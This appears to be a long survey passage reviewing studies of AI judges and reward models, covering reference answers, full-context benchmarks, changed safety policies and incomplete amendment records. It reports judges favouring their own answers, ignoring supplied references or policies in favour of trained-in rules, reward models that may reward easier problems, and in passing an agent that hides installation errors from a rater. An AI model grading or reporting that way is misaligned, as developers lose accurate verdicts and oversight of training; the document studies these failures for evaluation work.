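The second benchmark, Vibe-Eval, has 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by an expert. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered every question, and about five crowd workers compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. The table gives the Spearman (rank) correlation between the AI judges' ratings and the workers' average rating for each pair.

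| Extra material | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Guideline and reference answer | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The judges could see the image in every condition, so a missing image does not explain the low figures in the first row. Zou and colleagues had found that judges made little use of images when comparing answers. The reference answer states the relevant fact in words, and it helped far more than a general description of the image, which may not mention that fact.

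An individual crowd worker's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the average. Pro exceeded this with the reference answer alone, and Flash did once it also had the guideline. People's ratings also moved closer to the average when they had the privileged information, but by less than the AI judges' did. People may have had less to gain because they were already better at reading the image.

The comparison favours the AI judges in two ways. They graded each pair eight times, alternating the order of the answers, while a person rated it once, and repeated grading reduces random variation. The crowd workers whose five ratings were averaged to set the target also had the reference answers, so some of the AI judges' improvement may come from using the same text. That average can also be wrong, so a judge closer to it is not necessarily more accurate.

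Zhou and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about the Vibe-Eval guidelines. According to one passage, a language model wrote guidelines for each prompt from all the human ratings of that prompt, which would have given the judge information about the ratings it was meant to predict. According to another, the guidelines simply put correctness ahead of length, and the template in the appendix has only one general sentence, which favours concise answers when they are correct. This uncertainty doesn't affect the rows without a guideline, where the reference answer alone doubled Pro's correlation.

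A third test had human experts compare 136 pairs of solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Giving five AI judges full reference solutions raised their correlation with the experts by between 0.18 and 0.37, and the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.71. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, higher than two of the five judges with the full solution. Much of a reference's value in mathematics may therefore come from its final answer, which a program can check without an AI judge. However, the program cannot tell which solution is better when both end in the wrong answer, even if one is much closer to correct.

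### Whether a reference stops a judge from favouring its own answers

Judges can also go wrong by favouring long answers, heavily formatted answers or their own. For each bias, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on Vibe-Eval that it would also have made by following that bias alone. One error can count under several biases.

| Bias | Share of errors without extra material | Share with extra material |
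|---|---|---|
| Favouring longer answers | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| Favouring its own answers | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Favouring formatted answers | 20.0% | 9.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that privileged information reduces a judge's biases towards length and formatting but has no effect on self-preference, its tendency to favour its own answers. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each is a share of the judge's remaining errors. The judge's ratings were much closer to people's when it had the privileged information, so it probably made fewer errors in total, including fewer that favoured itself. The percentages would also fit totals as small as 30 errors without the information and 11 with it. With totals that small, the change in the self-preference share from 43.3% to 45.5% could easily be chance.

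Krumdick and colleagues instead compared how often judges accepted their own incorrect responses with how often they accepted those of other models. On average, judges accepted their own more often with every kind of reference. The difference was especially large when judges had no reference or one they had written themselves, and smaller when they had a human-written one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* reports no significant self-preference once judges had references.

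The results are compatible if a reference makes a judge less likely to accept its own mistakes but leaves some self-preference in the cases it still gets wrong. An independent reference is a better safeguard than one the judge wrote, because it is less likely to contain the judge's mistake. Using a different model as the judge would address self-preference more directly.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

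Without a reference, judges that score one response at a time often score it too high. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale. The paper suggests that most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with. A reference provides that comparison, but it can also lead judges to score responses too low.

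A news article can be summarized correctly in many ways. Suppose an article about a flood reports an evacuation and a closed bridge, and the reference summary mentions only the evacuation. A summary that mentions the bridge is also correct, but a judge that treats the reference as a complete list of facts will flag it as an error.

Kumar and colleagues gave their judge reference summaries for FRANK's news articles. With a reference summary in place of the article, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it reached with neither. Adding the reference to the article also hurt, removing 82% of the gain in precision from the article, even though the reference was correct. The judge may have treated anything the reference omitted as doubtful and not looked for support in the article.

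Kumar and colleagues found that a reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. Two correct answers to such a question should have nearly the same meaning, so the judge can usually treat a mismatch with the reference as a sign that the answer is wrong.

Even for a short factual question, a reference list can be out of date or omit correct answers, such as a synonym or a more specific answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured the effect on EVOUNA, a public collection of answers labelled by whether they agree with a reference list. After having annotators look up the facts, they estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. A mismatch with a reference is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it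 is right.

AI judges given only the reference list made the same kind of mistake. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that EVOUNA labeled incorrect but the annotators judged correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, these answers received average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 from judges given only the references, and 0.645 to 0.780 from judges also given retrieved facts.

The researchers chose these answers because their labels were misleading, so the scores do not measure how common the problem is. Judging by references alone wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5 of a larger set of 624 answers, which gives a better idea.

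Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm around this imbalance. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a serious false statement. If there is no match, it uses a short note compiled from Wikipedia. The search for the note uses only the question, so the answer being graded cannot affect which evidence the search returns.

The researchers fixed the design before testing it on 998 new answers, 400 of which the annotators checked. They measured strict error, the average score that correct answers lost, and lenient error, the average score that incorrect answers received. Compared with a judge that gave a yes or no from the references alone, FactForm cut strict error from 0.198 to 0.082 but raised lenient error from 0.027 to 0.073. The average of the two errors fell from 0.112 to 0.077. FactForm is clearly better if both errors matter equally,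 but a developer who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out might prefer the yes-or-no judge.

### When the judge's knowledge conflicts with the reference

A judge can also read the reference and not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 AI judges grade answers to questions from four datasets, first with the true reference and then with a false one. It instructed them to grade against the supplied reference, so when the reference was false, they should have accepted an answer that matched it and rejected the true answer.

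Some false references were plausible, such as another famous goalkeeper in place of Gianluigi Buffon. Others were random answers of the same type from other questions, so they were usually absurd. In one such case, both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge rejected the answer, reasoning that the enemy should be Shere Khan.

The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did especially badly with random references. Accuracy with the true reference differs between the two tests because they use different mismatched answers.

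| Judge | True reference, random test | Random false reference | True reference, plausible test | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
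| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Lee and colleagues say that all the judges had large drops, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B, which is trained to work through a problem before it answers, also did much better than the ordinary version. However, the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen 3 4B still lost 40 points with random references on SciQ. The problem may be shrinking in the strongest models, but developers who use cheaper judges still face it.

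Judges also ignored the false references in different ways. With a random false reference on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the reference and rejected 85.5% of the true answers, as though an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted about 77% of the true answers, so it often graded as though it had no reference.

Several results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes the problem. The drop in accuracy nearly vanished when the false reference was the answer the judge itself had given. Drops were larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and they were small on questions about facts that change quickly. The last result is reassuring for the use of references newer than the judge's training data, because the judge seems more willing to accept a reference when the facts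 change quickly.

Instructions helped only in part. On SciQ with random references, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because it used the reasoning to argue against the reference. With plausible false references, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

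Whether a judge should always follow the reference depends on how reliable the reference is. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests with deliberately wrong references, a judge sometimes overruled the reference and graded the response correctly. Lee and colleagues would count that as a failure, because their judges were told to follow the reference. In a real evaluation, nobody knows in advance which references are wrong. The judge could report a suspected error separately from its grade, and a person could then check the reference. Krumdick and colleagues asked their human annotators to report errors this way.

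### When a reference is worth supplying

References are most useful for questions with one correct answer that the judge cannot reliably find on its own. Someone has to verify them first, because a reference with a plausible mistake does more damage than no reference. This limits references mainly to benchmarks and fixed sets of training questions, since a new user request usually has no verified answer.

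When many different outputs are acceptable, as in summarisation, the judge needs the source, and Kumar and colleagues' results suggest leaving out the reference. When a factual question has an incomplete list of reference answers, a developer can accept outputs that match the list and send the rest to a judge that has evidence. Guidelines are an alternative for open-ended tasks because they can state what a good answer must do without fixing its content, but they need testing on items that were not used to write them.

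A developer can also check whether a judge uses its reference as intended. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives three AI judges the case, a reference solution and the essay. It also has them grade the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The correct reference solution should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. A judge that gives high marks to the solution from the wrong case is probably rewarding competent legal prose. A developer could also swap in a false reference, as Lee and colleagues did, to test whether the judge follows a reference it disagrees with.

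## Tests of judges and reward models that are given the whole context

An AI judge that has the source, the request and the grading rules isn't missing any context, so its errors must have another cause. It may misread the material, weigh the criteria wrongly, or rely on what it learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 response pairs for testing such judges. For each pair, the judge is given the user's request, the source and both responses. In one pair, the user asks who has the first pick in the NBA draft, and the source describes the 2015 lottery, which the Minnesota Timberwolves won. Both responses report this, but one adds that the Los Angeles Lakers received the first pick for 2018. The judge should prefer the other response, because nothing in the source supports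 the addition.

Often each response is better in a different respect, so the researchers told the judges to apply the criteria in a fixed order. Judges first check whether a response refuses to answer and, if so, whether the source justifies the refusal. If both responses give an answer, judges choose the more faithful one, meaning the one whose claims the source supports. If the two are equally faithful, they choose the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one.

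The benchmark has eight splits of about 250 response pairs each, and in each split a single criterion decides the winner. Some pairs come from existing human annotations. For others, a language model wrote a bad response or made a good one worse, for instance by inserting unnecessary quotations from the source.

### Consistent accuracy

Each judge sees every pair of responses twice, in opposite orders. Its consistent accuracy is the share of pairs for which it picks the right response both times. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25% (0.5 × 0.5), and one that always picked the first response would score 0%. A judge that always picked the response with more commas would make the same choice in both orders, so it would score about 50% if commas had nothing to do with quality. A score between 25% and 50% is therefore not clear evidence of skill.

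The best of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, reached 55.3%, and the best judge fine-tuned for grading, SFRJudge-70B, reached 51.4%. These figures are lower than ordinary accuracy because a judge had to be right in both orders. o1 was right in at least one of the two orders 68.3% of the time. Averaging 55.3% and 68.3% gives its accuracy on a single reading, 61.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

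Xu, Bansal and colleagues conclude that judges are inconsistent rather than consistently wrong, which is true of OffsetBias but not of o1. OffsetBias, a small judge, was right with the responses in both orders on 32.6% of pairs and in at least one order on 73.1%. The o1 model was wrong in both orders on about 32% of pairs and changed its choice on only 13%.

The table gives consistent accuracy by split. The last column shows results for a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained to reason before it answers.

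| What decides the winner | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question is answerable, so the refusal is wrong | 96.0% | 87.6% | 71.6% | 89.6% |
| The question is unanswerable, so the refusal is right | 48.4% | 32.4% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| Faithfulness of answers | 84.4% | 60.8% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| Faithfulness of summaries | 59.2% | 54.8% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
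| Completeness of answers | 48.4% | 40.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| Completeness of summaries | 63.7% | 53.4% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Conciseness of answers | 15.3% | 44.7% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Conciseness of summaries | 27.0% | 36.1% | 30.7% | 29.5% |

A judge that always preferred a definite answer to a refusal would score 100% in the table's first row and 0% in the second. Every model in the table tends to prefer definite answers, so its high score on answerable questions partly reflects that bias. A judge like this would catch the mistaken second-floor refusal, but it would often also reject the same reply when the passages gave no price. A model trained on its verdicts would learn to answer when it should decline.

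### Weighing the criteria

On conciseness of answers, o1 did worse than chance, usually choosing the padded response. The better responses in this split averaged 116 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the worse ones 281. Xu, Bansal and colleagues point to judges' known preference for longer responses. Alternatively, o1 may have counted the extra quotations as useful content. The instructions put completeness before conciseness, so in that case o1 would have applied the rules in the right order and disagreed only about what counts as relevant.

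OffsetBias scored highest on this split, at 46.3%. It has only 8 billion parameters, but its developers tuned it on data meant to reduce such biases, and this training seems to have helped more than general ability.

The researchers tested whether the order of criteria had confused the judges by giving them only the criterion that decided each split. Accuracy rose most for conciseness and unanswerable questions, but the gains were small overall, and the judges were hardly more consistent. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in applying even one criterion.

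Judges also reached some correct verdicts by using the wrong criterion. GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges had written for their correct verdicts and checked whether each had used the intended criterion for the pair. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Judges usually used the intended criterion when it was refusal or faithfulness, but often did not when it was completeness or conciseness. The size of the drop is uncertain because GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the benchmark, and a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its verdict.

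A majority vote of three judges seldom beat the best of the three. Their agreement was so low (Krippendorff's alpha was barely above 0.2, where 0 is chance) that they can't all have been making the same mistakes. But voting improves on independent judges only if each is right more than half the time. Three independent judges who were each right 40% of the time would reach a correct majority only 35% of the time.

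Judges were also generally less accurate on longer sources, across five equal groups of pairs sorted by source length, from under 250 tokens to over 11,000. Accuracy fell more for GPT-4o than for o1, while SFRJudge-70B stayed steady. Length may explain only part of the fall, because the groups also differed in what they tested. Sources averaged 414 tokens in the split on faithful answers, where most of the stronger models did fairly well, and 1,557 in the split on concise summaries, where they did badly.

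### People and GPT-4o on the same passages

ContextualJudgeBench does not show how well people would do with the same material. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on a simpler task. TREC is a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, participants submitted 45 sets of answers to questions from Bing's search logs, with citations for the sentences. A judge read one sentence and the first passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and decided whether the passage gave it full, partial or no support. The judgment depended only on that passage, so both the people and GPT-4o had the full context.

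The human judges labeled 6,742 sentences on 22 topics from scratch and chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% on another 14 topics (4,165 sentences), where they saw GPT-4o's label first. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published label counts, is about 0.33 in the first condition and 0.57 in the second. Seeing GPT-4o's label may have helped the judges notice text they would have missed, or they may have deferred to it. The topics also differed between the two conditions, which may explain some of the increase.

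When the human judges worked from scratch, GPT-4o rated support higher than they did for 31% of sentences and lower for 13%. For example, one sentence said that Taylor Swift had become less naive about relationships as she matured. The cited passage quoted an unnamed source who said that after one breakup she was "way less naive". The human judge rated this as no support, and GPT-4o rated it as partial support.

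To find out whether GPT-4o or the original judges were right more often, another person labelled 537 of their disagreements from scratch. Where the original judges had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original judge 31% and with neither 18%. Where the original judges had seen GPT-4o's labels, the figures were 52%, 37% and 11%.

These percentages apply only to disagreements, but they allow a rough estimate for all the sentences that people judged from scratch. If the independent judge was always right, and every label on which GPT-4o and the original judge agreed was correct, GPT-4o was right on 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.51 ≈ 78% of sentences and the original judges on 70%. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o and the original judges may sometimes have made the same mistake, and nobody rechecked the labels on which they agreed. The comparison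 also depends on one person's judgment.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, labelled the same disputed sentences and agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly. On the sentences that the original judges had labelled from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with those judges. This is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right, because language models can share tendencies. Both models chose partial support for about half of the disputed sentences, whereas the independent judge chose full support for half of them.

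Thakur and colleagues also read examples of the errors. Human judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o failed to distinguish police from security specialists, missed claims at the end of a sentence, and chose "partial support" when the sentence and the passage shared only a theme. Both people and GPT-4o therefore failed to use evidence they had, even when it was no longer than a paragraph.

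These errors did much less harm to the ranking of systems. Human judges working from scratch and GPT-4o each ranked the systems by how well the citations supported the answers. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.88, so they put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Many errors cancel when a system's score is an average over hundreds of sentences, if the judge is about equally generous to every system. Training often uses scores for single responses, which don't benefit from this averaging.

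### Changing the definition of unsafe

The grading rules are part of the context too, and a judge may have learned different rules in training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a safety policy in their prompt. Their 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models fine-tuned for safety classification. The largest of their own datasets had 779 French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean requests to language models.

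The standard policy covered five categories, including misinformation, self-harm and sexual content, and counted a request as unsafe only if its severity was high. In most categories, a request for neutral information had low severity. Annotators had recorded the category and severity of every request, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under a new policy without relabeling the requests. They wrote two variants of the standard policy.

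- Variant A made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- Variant B made any mention of the five categories unsafe, so a request for resources on self-harm became unsafe.

Removing the policy from the prompt changed the judges' average accuracy by at most 0.02. A developer who checked the judges only against labels based on the standard policy could therefore believe the judges were following it, even if they were applying similar rules learned in training. Under the policy variants, over 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%.

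One control tested whether the judges could follow an unfamiliar policy at all. The policy classed any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges were over 95% accurate on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. The researchers then applied the sports policy to the multilingual requests, which never mention sports, so every request should have counted as safe, however harmful. Most judges still followed the policy, but Tiny Aya (a small model from Cohere) and the two Claude models got 15–45% of the requests wrong.

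In another control, the prompt asked for category 1 or category 2 instead of unsafe or safe. The distinctions were the same, but the instructions no longer mentioned safety. With these labels, the variants changed more than twice as many verdicts. Alloula and colleagues infer that the judges had understood the policies, but that the boundary they had learned for the word "unsafe" interfered with how they applied them.

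That reading is plausible, but a changed verdict isn't necessarily correct. The table gives mean balanced accuracy on the multilingual data, first for judging requests and then for judging models' responses to them.

| Policy and item judged | Asked for safe or unsafe | Asked for category 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, requests | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Variant A, requests | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Variant B, requests | 54.1% | 55.9% |
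| Standard, responses | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A, responses | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B, responses | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The neutral labels restored accuracy on requests under variant A but barely helped on requests under variant B and made verdicts on responses much worse. Developers would have to test the labels on their own policy before using them.

The judges were also instructed to answer without explaining. This may have made the policies harder to apply, since reasoning usually helped judges follow Lee and colleagues' false references.

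Judges accepted new facts more readily than new rules. The researchers wrote 194 English requests and responses that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, when the training data of many of the judges ended. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, about 10%. Similar explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests, probably because the judges' training data already covered most of the terms. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words, which their training data probably covered less well.

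A judge's accuracy under the standard policy had no significant correlation with how readily it followed a new one. A company that selects a judge by its agreement with human labels could therefore end up enforcing the safety policy of the laboratory that trained the judge rather than its own. Some resistance to new policies may be deliberate, since a safety judge that accepted any policy would be easy to misuse.

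### Reward models without the question

A reward model gives a score without an explanation, so researchers have to alter its input to find out what the score depends on. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models for mathematics this way. These models learned from solutions labelled right or wrong, rather than from comparisons as in RLHF, and their scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

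The researchers removed the question, replaced it with another item's question, or changed its numbers, and measured how much the score moved. Removing the question moved scores the least. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, changing the numbers moved them the most.

They then had another model write several solutions to each problem and had each reward model choose one. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks for three of the reward models. An outcome model scores a solution as a whole, while a process model scores each step.

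| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, choosing from 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, outcome, choosing from 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, process, choosing from 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Skywork lost only 0.4 points without the question, but selection had added only 2.1 points even with it. Removing the question eliminated between 19% and 29% of the gain from selection for these three models. A larger Skywork model's score fell even less, from 67.4 to 67.2.

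Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the models reward coherent reasoning without checking whether it answers the question. The results also fit a less worrying explanation, which is that most differences between the candidates would be visible without the question, because they were all solutions to the same problem and a written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers. When given the wrong question, the Llama models chose slightly worse answers than no selection would have given, so the models did use a question when they had one.

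The test therefore doesn't show how a reward model would score a flawless solution to a different problem. A reward model that mainly checks coherence might give such a solution a high score even with the right question in its input. Training on that score would reward the model being trained for solving an easier problem than the one it was given.

A stricter test keeps the responses fixed and changes which one is best. *RMGAP* (2026) does this by starting with several responses to a request and having a language model write a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which only that response fits. A reward model that ignored the prompt would choose the same response every time, so it could be right for only one of the prompts.

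### Inputs as long as a novel

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Most of the models were generative reward models, which write a verdict with an explanation, as AI judges do. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the better response, by input length. Guessing would score 50%. The last row shows the same small model after the researchers trained it on long inputs.

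| Model | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 60.3 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

Scores far below 50% are partly due to models failing to give a usable answer. With long inputs, models often broke the required format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Some models scored zero at every length from 16,000 tokens up.

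The rise for Gemini and Qwen 2.5 is also odd, since a longer input should not be easier to judge. The mix of tasks may differ between lengths, so comparing different models at the same length is safer than comparing one model across lengths. Model size alone does not explain the results at 128,000 tokens, where Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 were 44 points apart despite being almost equally large.

Another weakness is that the researchers used automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer for summaries, to label which response was better. A judge that preferred a good summary worded differently from the reference would lose points. The verdicts of people who had read the whole text would be a better standard.

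The training method makes long inputs easier to label. The researchers first picked out the passages that mattered for a verdict and had a strong model judge the responses from those alone. They then put the discarded text back and trained their model to reach the same verdict from the full input. The label remains correct as long as the discarded text contained nothing relevant. In a second stage, they trained the model to prefer explanations that agreed with its verdicts.

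This raised the average accuracy of Qwen 3 8B on long inputs from 38.4% to 62.1%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.1%. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which has short inputs, fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Two reward models that output only a number gained about 2 points from a version of the same training. Tang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the models' high starting accuracy and the modest amount of training data. But these models also had no answer format to get wrong, so learning to give a usable verdict may account for much of the generative models' gain.

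### Which failures newer models have reduced

On ContextualJudgeBench, reasoning models were clearly better at checking short answers against a source, but hardly better at penalising unnecessary length. Training Llama 3.3 to reason raised its consistent accuracy by 18 points on answerable questions, 8 on unanswerable ones and 6 on faithfulness of answers. Its accuracy did not change on faithfulness of summaries and fell by 1 to 2 points on conciseness. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Accuracy on faithfulness of answers rose from 68.0% with GPT-4o to 84.4% with o1, but accuracy on conciseness of answers rose only from 12.9% to 15.3%.

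All the models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so current judges may weigh the criteria better. A high score for detecting unsupported claims would not show that they do, because o1 scored high on that and very low on conciseness.

Whether newer judges follow instructions that conflict with their training depends on the model and the instruction. GPT-5 had little trouble following Lee and colleagues' false references. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most to a changed safety policy, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also from 2025, was among those that adapted least. A developer can test for this by reversing one rule in the prompt and counting how many of the affected verdicts change.

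## Tests of judges given an incomplete record or distracting information

Benchmark designers can guarantee a judge the full context because they choose both the material and the errors, but a company that checks answers against its own records cannot. For example, a judge might have to confirm that a cited regulation is still in force by using an amendment record, which lists which documents replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, give several reasons why such records are seldom complete: official consolidated texts lag behind new amendments, software that extracts links from documents misses some, and a register covers only the documents that its makers included. Records can also contain false links. Two of the paper's authors checked 34 links in an amendment record that an AI system had extracted from Indian rules on rooftop solar power,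 and found five that did not correspond to any change.

A judge with no record has to work out from the documents whether one replaced the other, but a record that lists no replacement appears to answer that question.

The more complete a record of replacements is, the more strongly the absence of an entry suggests that a document wasn't replaced. If the record lists a share c of all replacements and no false ones, the absence of an entry multiplies the odds of replacement by 1 − c. Suppose the texts alone make replacement 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1. If the record lists half of all replacements, the absence of an entry cuts the odds to 4.5 to 1, and replacement is still 82% likely. If the record lists 99% of them, the probability falls to about 8%. A judge that doesn't know c has the same problem as the rater who reads an installation log that shows no errors without knowing how often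 the agent hides them.

### Replaced internet standards

Shah and colleagues tested judges on documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards and related papers as numbered RFCs. Its index records which RFC replaced which. They drew 48 replacements from the index and, for each, wrote four answers to questions about which document specified a topic on a given date.

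| Answer | What it cites | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, after its replacement | No |
| Control | The new RFC, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old RFC, before the new one existed | Yes |
| Decoy | A different old RFC, which a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes |

A judge that objects to every old citation would catch the fault but fail the date control, and one that objects whenever a newer document covers the same subject would fail the decoy.

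One fault is a citation of RFC 6312, a July 2011 document on IPv6 in mobile networks. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence announcing a replacement from the abstracts, so the judge had to infer that RFC 6342 had replaced RFC 6312.

A judge got credit for finding a fault only if it said that the cited document had been replaced. This rule matters because judges often objected for other reasons. Given both texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but never on the grounds that the cited RFC had been replaced or did not yet exist.

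When the judges also received a line from the correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A program that only looked up the record would catch all 48, so a test with a correct record reveals little about the judge. The researchers then deleted half of the links at random, so that for 24 of the faults the record listed the replaced RFC as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught.

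| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults when given the "in force" line than when given the texts alone. All four drops are statistically significant, and no judge caught a fault with the line that it had missed without it. A second random deletion, which shared 12 of its 24 links with the original, produced similar drops.

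The file was faulty, but the judges also had the texts that would have exposed the gap, so they seem to have failed to use the evidence. A careful expert might also have trusted an official-looking record, though, and the experiment did not include an expert for comparison.

The judges didn't comment on most of the faults they missed. A reader pointed out that they had no way to report a conflict, because the permitted reasons didn't include one. The researchers added that option in a further run. Gemini then reported a conflict between the record and the texts on 14 of the 24 faults, but the other judges each did so on three at most. The missing option therefore explains much of Gemini's silence, but not that of the other judges.

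### Rewording the record or warning about it

"In force" is false for a replaced document, so the judges might have believed a false statement. "No replacement recorded" is true, but switching to that wording produced no significant recovery. An omission was enough to suppress all the catches Gemma had made from the texts and most of those made by Gemini and GPT-5.5.

Two other changes worked better. One presented the "in force" line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and the other added a warning that the record omitted some replacements. With either change, Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of their lost catches, while Gemma recovered few. Claude returned to its text-only level, but it had only eight catches to recover, and the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

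The warning also brought back false alarms. With the texts alone, Gemini wrongly flagged six of the 48 decoys, GPT-5.5 eight and Claude nine. Adding the "in force" line, which was correct for every decoy, reduced these counts to zero, zero and four, but the warning raised them again to six, eight and seven. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges had switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing the two against each other in each case.

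The warning may still be worthwhile. The published counts allow a calculation of balanced accuracy over all 48 faults and 48 decoys.

| Judge | Texts only | Half the links | Half the links, with a warning | Correct record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

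Without a warning, the damaged record made Gemini clearly worse but made little overall difference to Claude and Gemma, because they raised fewer false alarms, which offset most of their additional misses. With a warning, all four judges did slightly better than they had with no record, since they could still use the half of the links that remained. Each judge gained between one and six answers out of 96, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

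### What the deleted links do not settle

Shah and colleagues say they cannot explain why the judges behaved this way. The judges may have trusted the record because nothing suggested that it was incomplete. The status line may also have stood out more than the evidence because it was short and came just before the task. The results with the warning support the first explanation, since the line was still just as short and prominent. But each change was tested with only one wording, and Gemma hardly responded to any of them.

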